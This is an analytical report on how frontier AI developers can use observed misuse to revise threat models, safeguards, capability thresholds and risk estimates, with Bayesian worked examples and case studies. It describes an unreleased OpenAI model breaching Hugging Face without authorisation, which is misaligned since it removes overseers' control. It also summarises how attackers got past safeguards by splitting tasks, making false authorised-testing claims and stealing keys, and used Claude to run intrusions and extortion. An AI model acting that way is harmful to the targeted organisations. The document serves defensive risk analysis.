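# Using Evidence of Real-World AI Misuse to Revise Threat Models, Safeguards and Capability Thresholds

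## What is assessed before release and what misuse reveals afterwards

Before each release, developers of the most capable AI models, called frontier models, judge how much harm people could do with the new model. They rely on tests and expert opinion because the model has no customers yet. After release, some customers use it for fraud, hacking or other purposes that the provider forbids, and some of those cases are discovered. Observed misuse is harmful or prohibited use of a released AI system that its provider, a victim or an investigator has detected. Developers can compare this misuse with what they expected and decide whether their assessment has to change.

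Many developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out their thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks. Anthropic and OpenAI published early ones in late 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A hacked mailbox falls far short of that, and OpenAI handles such cases outside the framework. Small cases can still be relevant to severe risks, because a thief who copies one company's customer database may take many of the same steps as an attacker who shuts down a power grid.

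### From threat model to safeguards

Before releasing a model that writes and debugs software well enough to help someone break into a company's network, its developer needs a threat model, which is an explicit account of who could cause harm with the model, by which steps, and how the model would help. Security specialists call the steps of a computer intrusion a kill chain. An attacker studies the target, finds a weakness, writes code to exploit it, gets in, moves to more valuable machines, and then steals or destroys data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, advises developers to write out this chain and state what skills and tools each step requires. The analysis in the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) then turns to bottlenecks, the steps that attackers find hardest. If novices usually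 fail because they can't find a usable weakness, a model that finds one for them helps them far more than a model that improves the grammar of their phishing emails.

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with the model than with the other means available, so it depends on what the model is compared with. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools, while OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools that existed in 2021 as its baseline. Researchers can measure uplift in a controlled trial, where one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it with an alternative such as a search engine. How much uplift is too much is a matter of judgement. Most companies' frameworks refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that the industry has not agreed on what "significant" means.

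From the threat model the developer derives a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which it says that stronger safeguards are necessary. Company thresholds for cyberattacks have converged on two abilities. One is helping people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is carrying out a whole attack with no human involved. OpenAI grades its threshold by severity:

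- **High** covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to cyber operations at scale. It might automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.
- **Critical** covers a model that, without human intervention, can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and execute new attack strategies against such targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

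Developers set thresholds by a model's capabilities as a proxy for the harm that concerns them. According to the Forum, thresholds based on risk would measure the right thing, but nobody can yet estimate risk reliably, whereas developers can at least test what a model is able to do.

The tests only approximate real attacks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text; a cyber range is a larger simulated network. The Forum points out that in a capture-the-flag exercise the model is told exactly what to look for, unlike an attacker facing a real target, and that cyber ranges lack defenders who might notice the intruder. OpenAI tries to avoid underestimating a capable adversary by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best software tools it can attach. It still treats the result as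 "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use and misuse. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reads the results and determines whether the model has crossed the threshold.

If it has, the developer must add safeguards, measures that stop or limit misuse. For the intrusion model, these might start with refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests for ransomware. A classifier, a separate model that scans prompts or outputs and blocks or flags those that appear harmful, catches some of what the refusals miss. Staff watch for suspicious patterns over weeks and ban accounts. The developer may also offer the strongest abilities only through trusted access, which loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

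Each of these safeguards can fail. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to provide help its safeguards are meant to block. An attacker can also evade a classifier by splitting a malicious request into harmless-looking pieces. Computer security requests are especially hard to judge because a website's owner and an attacker may ask the same question about the same login page, and only the context distinguishes them. Developers look for such failures through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail so that engineers can fix the faults before release.

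A developer may still release a model that crosses a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes an "if-then" structure in which, if a model has the dangerous ability, the developer adds safeguards and then asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework requires a High model to have sufficient safeguards before deployment and a Critical model to have them while still in development.

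OpenAI went through much of this sequence in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability. The finding was preliminary. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI nevertheless paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and restricted network access. OpenAI took these steps in response to test results, before the public could have misused the model.

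### What developers assume before release

A pre-release assessment relies on assumptions that laboratory tests cannot settle. Four of them matter most for the intrusion model, and real-world use can contradict any of the four.

Frameworks mostly address the risk that a model will make an unskilled person dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they generally set no threshold for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although such groups may be able to do the most damage. The Forum's explanation is that experts may gain less from the tools at first. That is a reasonable guess, but finding an expert group that relies on the model in its intrusions would be evidence against it.

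The developer has also guessed which steps attackers need help with. Suppose it trains the model to refuse to write exploits, then finds that intruders download exploits elsewhere and use the model to sort stolen files by value. The refusals may work perfectly, but they don't cover the step the intruders use the model for.

A capability test shows whether a model can do something, but not how many people will ask it to. That number matters because a small amount of help to a great many novices might do as much harm as a large amount of help to one group. The Forum leaves open how a threshold should treat such cumulative uplift. The number also affects monitoring. OpenAI says one possible argument that a safeguard is adequate is that monitors will catch malicious users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, but a review team that can handle a hundred suspicious accounts a month may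 be unable to handle ten thousand.

The last assumption is about how well the safeguards hold. Red-teamers work for a limited time, but attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available. The Forum warns that safeguards can become less effective after release as people develop new ways around them, and it advises developers to keep measuring their effectiveness. In its framework, OpenAI commits to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected.

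Providers see only part of the misuse. Some users spread their requests over several accounts, and anyone who downloads a model with published weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without a provider monitoring its use. The number of observed cases therefore depends on both how much misuse there is and how likely it is to be detected.

### Misuse by people and unauthorised action by models

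News reports often cover misuse alongside a different problem, models that cause harm without anyone asking them to. OpenAI plans separate safeguards for "a malicious user" and for "a misaligned model", meaning one that causes the harm autonomously. The difference is whether a person intended the harm. A criminal who names a target and leaves a model to carry out every step of the break-in is still misusing it.

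In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model acted without authorisation, and no customer was behind the breach. The following month OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named the breach and the Astra finding together as signs of growing risk, though Astra took no part in the breach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also covered both, and reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. More cases of unauthorised action later came out, including the hacking of an Australian government website. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

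Misuse by customers and breaches by a developer's own model need separate accounts because they call for different remedies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that after the breach, the company restructured its research systems to cut frontier training off from the live internet, put further barriers around the models, and extended monitoring to all internal uses that involve tools. Isolating a training run does not stop a paying customer from asking for malware, and checking customers' identities would not have kept OpenAI's own model out of Hugging Face.

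The two kinds of evidence overlap when a model breaks into a real company. The breach was relevant to capability because it demonstrated an ability that a malicious customer might use if the developer released the model. It did not show how many people would try to misuse such a model, or whether the classifiers would stop them. Anyone who counts it as observed misuse will wrongly attribute some changes in safety practice to customers' behaviour.

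### Five things an observation can change

If a provider finds that a criminal used its model to break into several companies, safeguards are usually the quickest thing to change. The staff who run the service can ban the account at once, and engineers can retrain a classifier on the method that got past it. More senior people judge whether the safeguards as a whole are still sufficient. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group assesses this and makes a recommendation, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

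Changing the tests takes longer because it means turning what a criminal did into a task that a model can attempt under controlled conditions. Much of this is specialist work for evaluation teams and outside experts. OpenAI has committed to reassessing its evaluations as people develop better techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

A threat model may need revision if a case of misuse contradicts an assumption about attackers or about the steps they find hard. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers use incident reports and threat intelligence to make such revisions, and that they revisit the key assumptions as well as the list of attack methods. Analysts can draft the revision, but at OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group has to approve it.

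Capability thresholds tend to change more slowly than threat models or safeguards. They are part of a published policy, so changing them alters what the company has publicly committed to do. OpenAI issued its current High and Critical definitions in April 2025 and announced a rewrite of its framework sixteen months later. Thresholds are also slow to change because many concern disasters that have never happened, so past cases can be a poor guide to where to set them. OpenAI notes in a footnote that deployment experience is an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks may require strong safeguards against harms nobody has yet seen.

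A misuse case can also change the risk estimate, which is the developer's judgement of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. An analyst can revise this estimate the day the case comes in, although the revision may take much longer to affect an official decision. In nuclear engineering, analysts often start from the rate at which components have failed in the past, but frontier AI has little comparable data. The Frontier Model Forum describes frontier AI risk estimates as mostly qualitative, and where developers do use numbers, these often come from consulting experts. Two analysts can therefore disagree about how much the same break-in should change their estimates, because one had expected several such cases by now and the other had expected none.

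## How far an observed case should change a risk estimate

Two analysts who disagree about the same break-in can find the source of the disagreement if each writes the risk estimate as a product. For misuse of a released model, the expected harm in a year is:

attempts per year × share that get past the safeguards × chance of success with the model's help × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to use a model for break-ins. One in ten gets past the safeguards, 5% of those lead to a successful break-in, and each success costs the victim $400,000. That makes five successes and $2 million of harm a year. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the examples below on beliefs, rates and rising reports.

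Computer security has long used this form. Its most mature method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, breaks risk down into how often attackers act, how vulnerable the target is and how much the target loses when an attack succeeds, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

A blocked attempt adds to the count of attempts, but it helps measure how well the safeguards work only when compared with the attempts that got through. If a provider logs 90 blocked attempts and finds 10 bypasses, 10% of attempts appear to get past the safeguards. The true share is probably higher, because the provider sees every attempt it blocks but misses some that get through.

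A successful bypass is evidence that the safeguards are weaker than the provider thought, but by itself it doesn't show how likely an attack is to succeed, because someone who gets working malware out of a model may still fail to break into a network.

A completed attack is evidence about both the chance of success and the size of the harm. But estimating the chance of success also requires data on failed attacks, which is hard to find. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers reveal little, and mostly about attacks that worked, while victims can report only what they have detected. Dividing known successes by known attempts can therefore give a figure that is far too high.

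Some attacks would have succeeded without AI. If the criminals in the example would have managed two of their five break-ins with ordinary tools, the model added three break-ins and $1.2 million in harm. Learning that an attack would have succeeded anyway lowers the estimate of uplift but doesn't change the estimate of total harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) gives one reason to measure uplift against a fixed baseline year. If developers always compare a new model with the latest public tools, each model may seem to add little even as the absolute danger grows.

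### One case and a yes-or-no question

Some disagreements are about whether attackers can do a thing at all. Before the first known case, an analyst might put a 20% probability on the claim that real attackers can run an operation largely through a model, with people making only a few decisions. Bayes' rule gives the belief the analyst should hold after seeing a case. In odds form it reads:

odds after = odds before × (probability of such a case if the claim is true ÷ probability of it if the claim is false)

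A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. If the observed case is ten times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 2.5, which is a probability of 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 71%. With the same evidence, an analyst who began at 2% would reach 17%, and one who began at 60% would reach 94%.

The factor of ten needs its own justification. A report could appear even if attackers could not do this, because an investigator might mistake a skilled person's scripts for a model's work. If such mistakes are common, the report might be only twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, and an estimate of 20% would rise only to 33%.

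The analyst can multiply the odds again for a second case only if it is independent of the first. Two independent cases that each multiply the odds by ten would raise the estimate from 20% to 96%. The second report adds much less if both describe the same group, or if the same investigators could have made the same mistake twice. Once the analyst is nearly certain that attackers can do it, further cases are mainly evidence of how often they do.

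### From cases to a yearly rate

Suppose the analyst now wants to know how many such campaigns take place each year. Analysts often express uncertainty about a rate with a gamma distribution, a curve over the possible rates defined by two numbers. Gamma(1, 2) represents roughly what an analyst would know after seeing one campaign in two years of complete observation. Its mean is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5 campaigns a year.

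Over the next year the provider sees two campaigns. It believes its detection probability, the chance that someone notices and reports a case of misuse if it occurs, is 0.5. If campaigns occur independently and at a steady rate (a Poisson process), the analyst can update the estimate by addition. The two new cases raise the first parameter from 1 to 3. The year of observation adds only 0.5 to the second parameter, raising it from 2 to 2.5, because the provider expects to miss half of all campaigns. The result is Gamma(3, 2.5), with a mean of 1.2 campaigns a year. With perfect detection the full year would count, giving Gamma(3, 3) and a mean of 1.0.

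The estimate is well below the four campaigns that simple division would give (two seen and two missed) because the starting belief counts as two years of observation and the new evidence as only half a year. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about 0.3 and 2.5.

The same two cases can lower another analyst's estimate. Someone who started from Gamma(10, 2), a mean of five campaigns a year, expected the provider to catch two or three. When it catches two, that analyst's estimate falls from 5 to 4.8, while the estimate of the analyst who started at 0.5 more than doubles. Both calculations are correct, so to resolve their disagreement the analysts would have to argue about their starting points or wait for more data.

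The assumption of a steady rate is often wrong. Criminals copy methods they read about, and a new model can make an attack easier halfway through the year. Murray and colleagues observe that ransom payments and recovery costs also vary widely from year to year, so analysts may need to give older cases less weight or replace the risk model.

### When the number of reports rises

In the example, assuming 50% detection instead of perfect detection raised the estimate only from 1.0 to 1.2. The detection rate matters much more once cases accumulate. From the same starting belief, twenty campaigns seen over ten years imply 1.75 campaigns a year if the provider detects all of them, 3 if it detects half, and 7 if it detects a tenth. The reports alone cannot show which detection rate is right.

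The provider therefore needs separate evidence about detection, which it can get, for example, by planting cases. If testers run 50 mock campaigns through ordinary accounts and the monitoring team catches 20, the detection probability for that kind of campaign is about 40%, or lower if real criminals hide better than testers do.

Another method compares the provider's list of campaigns with a list compiled separately by outside investigators. Suppose the provider finds 20 campaigns, the investigators find 10, and 4 are on both lists. The provider caught 4 of the investigators' 10, which again suggests that it detects 40% of campaigns and that there are about 50 in total. This method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both mostly catch careless criminals, the lists will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low.

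Reports can also rise because the model has more users. The following invented figures separate the two effects:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported campaigns | 10 | 40 |
| Detection probability | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Estimated campaigns | 40 | 80 |
| Users (millions) | 50 | 100 |
| Estimated campaigns per million users | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Reports quadrupled, but the estimated number of campaigns only doubled, and the number per user did not change. An analyst estimating total harm should use the doubled figure, since the additional victims are real. The rate per user is the better measure of whether the model has become easier to abuse, and in this case there is no evidence that it has.

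Both corrections are crude. A million new users who are schoolchildren would add few ransomware attackers, so the number of accounts using the model for programming might be a better basis than the number of users. Detection rates also vary by crime, so an analyst should estimate them separately for each one. Ransomware victims always learn of the attack, because the attacker demands money, whereas a company may never notice that someone copied its files.

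### A published risk model of AI-enabled cybercrime

In a project led by the research organisation SaferAI, Murray and colleagues estimated such quantities for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state's hackers. For each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Estimating the number of attackers separately from the attempts per attacker lets them distinguish newcomers to crime from existing criminals who attack more often.

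Their risk model multiplies factors together, but none of them represents safeguards. They assumed that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities, on the grounds that jailbreaks still work against frontier models. They expect a safeguards factor to become more important as safeguards improve. Without one, a provider can't use the risk model to work out how much a blocked attempt or a bypass should change the total risk estimate.

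The modellers based the attack's chance of success on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what intruders do into 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to another. They estimated the probability that each necessary tactic succeeds if the one before it did, then multiplied the probabilities together. This assumes that a single failed step ends the attack, which they admit is a simplification.

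The modellers first estimated each risk as it would be without AI. In one scenario, a group of about ten criminals breaks into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies its data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The modellers started with about 700 affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. They assumed 200 of these were ten-person groups, then narrowed the number by target, type of extortion and method of entry, which left about 10. Three lines of reasoning gave 150, 350 and 400 attempts per group per year, and they settled on 200. They put the chance of success at 6.4% and the damage per successful attack at about $0.8 million, most of it the cost of recovery. Multiplying these figures gives total damage of about $102 million a year.

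The total is less precise than it looks. Changing only the number of groups, to the modellers' low value of 1 or high value of 40, would move the total to about $10 million or $410 million.

To estimate how much AI adds to the risk, the researchers had to link AI test scores to crime. For the tests, they chose Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. They asked cybersecurity experts how the number of attackers, the chance of success at each step and the other factors would change if attackers had an AI able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again.

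This procedure, known as a Delphi study, took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for the one ransomware scenario, according to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, the modellers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the scenario that the humans and the AI both estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The modellers combined the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values from each range and records the resulting totals.

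With the best AI of October 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. No single one of the four factors explained the increase in every scenario. In the ransomware scenario, human experts expected a much larger rise than simulated experts did, more than ten times larger in some comparisons, so the eight scenarios that rely on simulated experts may understate the risk. Criminals without AI had more trouble gaining higher privileges on a machine than moving to other machines, while those with AI had more trouble moving to other machines.

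Estimated losses from espionage and from ransomware against large companies were lower with AI than without it. This is odd because a skilled attacker can ignore a tool that doesn't help. The modellers attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to narrower ranges in the estimate with AI, which excluded the high values that raise an average. The decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes those attacks less dangerous.

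The modellers used real incidents mainly to estimate the risk without AI, drawing on police cases, industry surveys and ransom data, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. They also started from a list of real attempts to use AI, compiled by other researchers, when choosing which attacks to study. But they based the size of the uplift on test scores and expert judgement, and set none of those values from observed cases of AI misuse. SaferAI acknowledges that it has not yet checked the results against real incidents.

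*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses the same MITRE tactics to sort attacks that Anthropic investigated over a year. Modellers could use this data to see where in an attack criminals turn to AI, but they would still need a count of the failures to estimate how often each step succeeds.

One new case would barely change the estimated rate of successful attacks in the ransomware scenario, because the figures without AI already imply 128 a year. Its details might still matter, for instance if the attackers had used AI to complete a step that the experts thought AI could not help with.

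### Estimates for rarer and larger attacks

One case can matter far more when the event is rare. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a July 2026 study from the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. The study identifies the main bottleneck as "elite exploits", which work against widely used software, need no action by the user and give the attacker extensive control. It divides the risk into what attackers can do, what they are willing to do and the damage that follows.

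GovAI drew on past worms and a small survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters. It asked respondents to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits. Under this assumption, their median probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

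These figures do not measure how likely the supposition is to be true. A confirmed case of a moderately skilled group building such an exploit with AI would be direct evidence for the supposition and could justify a large change in the overall estimate, even if the group never released a worm.

Some disasters have no comparable past events to count. Another report in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series considers an attack that would black out about 100 million Americans for a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by the worst recorded cyberattack on a power grid. Analysts can use observed cases to learn only about individual steps in an attack on that scale, such as getting into a utility's control systems.

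### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Experts estimated most of the numbers for AI's effect in these risk models by judgement, so multiplying them gives another estimate, not a measurement. In the discussion under SaferAI's summary, a commenter argued that modellers would get better estimates by describing the AI model to experts and asking them directly for the yearly damage, because the multiplication leaves out effects that could each outweigh everything it includes. If attacks become very profitable, criminals will launch many more, and if losses mount, companies will improve their defences and governments may intervene. The commenter added that experts who agree on the narrow questions may still disagree about the total, and that the modellers' choice of structure then hides this disagreement.

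The modellers replied that the experts in their workshops had found narrow questions easier to answer, and that people asked only for a total may each be picturing a different attack. They cited research from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question into parts produced better judgements, but granted that the finding might not apply to their kind of model. They also didn't know whether multiplying the answers together cancels the benefit of asking narrower questions. Their stronger argument is that a total doesn't show where the risk comes from, which a company needs to know to choose a safeguard. They largely accepted the commenter's point about criminals and defenders reacting to each other, and called the static nature of their risk models probably the biggest drawback for now.

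SaferAI also cites the history of nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic attempt to estimate the probability of reactor accidents. The study found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators worried about. Critics attacked it, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979, but the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such faults.

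The precedent is a good argument for writing assumptions down where others can challenge them. It is a weaker argument for trusting the dollar totals, because nuclear engineers can largely list in advance the ways a reactor might fail, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can do the same for general-purpose AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They consider comparisons more useful, for example between the steps of an attack to decide where defenders should concentrate.

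SaferAI plans to use data from incident trackers, and to ask experts to estimate totals directly as a check on the totals it calculates by multiplication. Its risk models could already take in such evidence because each is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same technique for setting risk thresholds. In principle, analysts can revise a Bayesian network after each new incident, but researchers have not yet agreed on how to validate these networks or keep them up to date.

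## How observed attacks change threat models and capability tests

A new incident can change the probabilities in a Bayesian network without changing its structure. But if the threat model describes a novice who asks a chatbot for malware, and the real intruders are professionals whose software uses an AI model to carry out whole stages of a break-in, analysts have to revise the threat model's attackers and attack steps before they update the probabilities. Hacking has the richest public record of such cases.

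### The extortion case of August 2025

One criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's model Claude write and run software, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000, and occasionally more.

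Claude took part at every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones, collected passwords inside victims' networks and disguised malicious programs so security software would miss them. It then read the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and drafted ransom notes tailored to each victim. The criminal had given it a file of standing instructions, which included preferred methods and a false claim that the work was authorised security testing. Within those instructions, Claude decided how to get into networks and which data to take.

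Anthropic concluded that analysts can no longer infer an attacker's skill from the complexity of an attack, because a model can supply the expertise instantly. The case better supports the narrower claim that a model increases how much one person can do. The instruction file listed intrusion methods in detail, which suggests that this criminal was already skilled. In a risk model, the change mainly raises the number of attempts per attacker. The criminal also used Claude for steps that a refusal to write exploits would not cover, such as setting the ransom amounts.

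Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity, added a second detection method and passed technical details to partners.

### GTG-1002 and its critics

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a more automated operation by what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group. It labelled the group GTG-1002, short for "generative threat group", its term for an actor that abuses AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

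The group had written software that used Claude to split an attack into small technical tasks and pass them to other copies of itself. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their sustained activity eventually led to their detection, but by then the campaign was well under way.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 campaign, whereas it considered the human in the extortion case to have been "very much in the loop". The GTG-1002 operators chose the targets and gave approval at a few points, such as before Claude broke into a system or copied data out of it. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and exploring the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the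 attack. Anthropic inferred Claude's autonomy partly from the pace of the requests, which reached several operations per second.

Claude's output also contained fabrications. It sometimes included passwords that did not work, or public information presented as a discovery, so the operators had to check it. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It concluded overall that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had fallen substantially, and that less experienced groups may now be able to mount attacks on this scale. In a shorter summary, Anthropic added that the operation relied on model features that were missing or much less developed a year earlier.

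Many security specialists doubted Anthropic's account of cyberattacks automated with Claude. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some called the account "made up" and others thought Anthropic had overstated the incident. Kevin Beaumont, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Digitpatrox's repost of the article, argued that existing detection tools would probably catch the open-source software the attackers had used. A consultant quoted by The Stack complained that Anthropic had given defenders no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as network addresses, that they could look for in their own systems.

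Other critics focused on Claude's role. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covers doubts about the 90% figure. Toby Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted that many in the industry found the AI's contribution unclear. SC Media calculated that a handful of successes among 30 targets is a success rate of roughly 10 to 17%, which could mean either that the defences held or that the AI-driven approach had serious limits.

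Beaumont's point is compatible with Anthropic's account. Anthropic agrees that the tools were mostly ordinary, but considers it new that a model was operating them. A low success rate is also compatible with high autonomy, since a model can run an attack by itself and fail. Analysts should still use the low rate when they estimate the chance of success.

The doubts about the 80 to 90% figure are harder to answer because outsiders cannot check it. The figure also depends on what one counts. In the sequence above, the human's share of the time was only about 3 or 4%, but that time included the decision to attack. The case is informative even without the percentage. If Anthropic is right about who was responsible, a well-resourced state group chose to have a model carry out long stretches of real intrusions, which is evidence against the guess that experts gain little from these tools at first.

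MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack techniques that threat modellers share, now includes GTG-1002. Its entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, lists more than two dozen standard techniques used in the operation, including scanning for vulnerabilities, using valid accounts and obtaining AI. Analysts can now compare the campaign with older ones step by step. But the list doesn't record how much supervision the model needed, so a modeller who used only the list would miss what Anthropic thought was new.

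Unlike a capture-the-flag exercise, a capability test based on GTG-1002 would give the model software that divides up the work and stores results between sessions, several simulated companies to attack at once, and hours to do it, with a human approving only a few steps. Testers would also have to record false claims, such as invented passwords, because operators could leave a model alone for longer if it stopped making them. Anthropic's published response was mostly about detection. The company improved its cyber classifiers and began work on early warning of autonomous attacks, but announced no new capability test or threshold change.

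### Cases reported in 2026

By September 2026 Anthropic believed that the way GTG-1002 operated had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The hacking cases all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they are good evidence of what attackers can do but not of how often they do it.

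The most striking challenge to assumptions about attackers comes from a lone French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) who targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14. This person directed groups of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw, and built a search engine for looking up a political movement's associates in stolen records. Anthropic argues that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. The hacktivist's success rate of at least one in three was higher than GTG-1002's, although political parties and media outlets are probably easier targets than large technology companies.

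A Russian espionage operation changed an assumption about how much detection hinders attackers. The group, whose activity Anthropic considers consistent with public reporting on the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malicious programs and, if so, rebuilt them until they went undetected. Defenders have long counted on detection to slow attackers down, because attackers had to rewrite each detected tool by hand. If agents do the rewriting, most of the burden falls on defenders, at least in theory, according to Anthropic.

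Finding unknown flaws may also have become easier. A Chinese-speaking group that included two computing undergraduates had Claude examine security products and network equipment around the clock. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-day findings in a month, and the group confirmed several flaws in its own laboratory.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), a criminal group planned to use the exploit on many victims at once to bypass two-factor authentication in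 a popular administration tool. The criminals made errors that probably hindered them, and the flaw now has a patch. Google does not think they used its Gemini model, according to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, so Google presumably had no record of their prompts and had to infer the AI's role from other evidence.

The clearest evidence about scale comes from suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys developers had left in them. Another broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A risk model that multiplies the number of break-ins by an average loss would understate the harm if the average came from attacks with a single victim.

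Attackers gave Claude widely varying degrees of autonomy. Some used it as a programming assistant, while others left groups of agents working for hours or days. People usually still chose the targets and turned the stolen data into money. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of severity, because in several of the most serious compromises a human directed every step. A threat model that flagged only attacks without human direction would underrate those cases.

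Several attackers also undermined the assumption, used in safeguards, that the account holder is the person using the model. They stole API keys, which are codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense, so their requests appeared to come from a legitimate customer. Identity checks do little to stop someone using another customer's key. One Russian-speaking criminal took keys from an AI vendor, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but none of those attempts reached it.

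Anthropic thinks that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that the main change was in the cost of labour, because models now do work that once required a team. This claim about uplift is a judgement, since nobody ran the same operations without AI for comparison.

### Google DeepMind's path from 12,000 attempts to 50 tests

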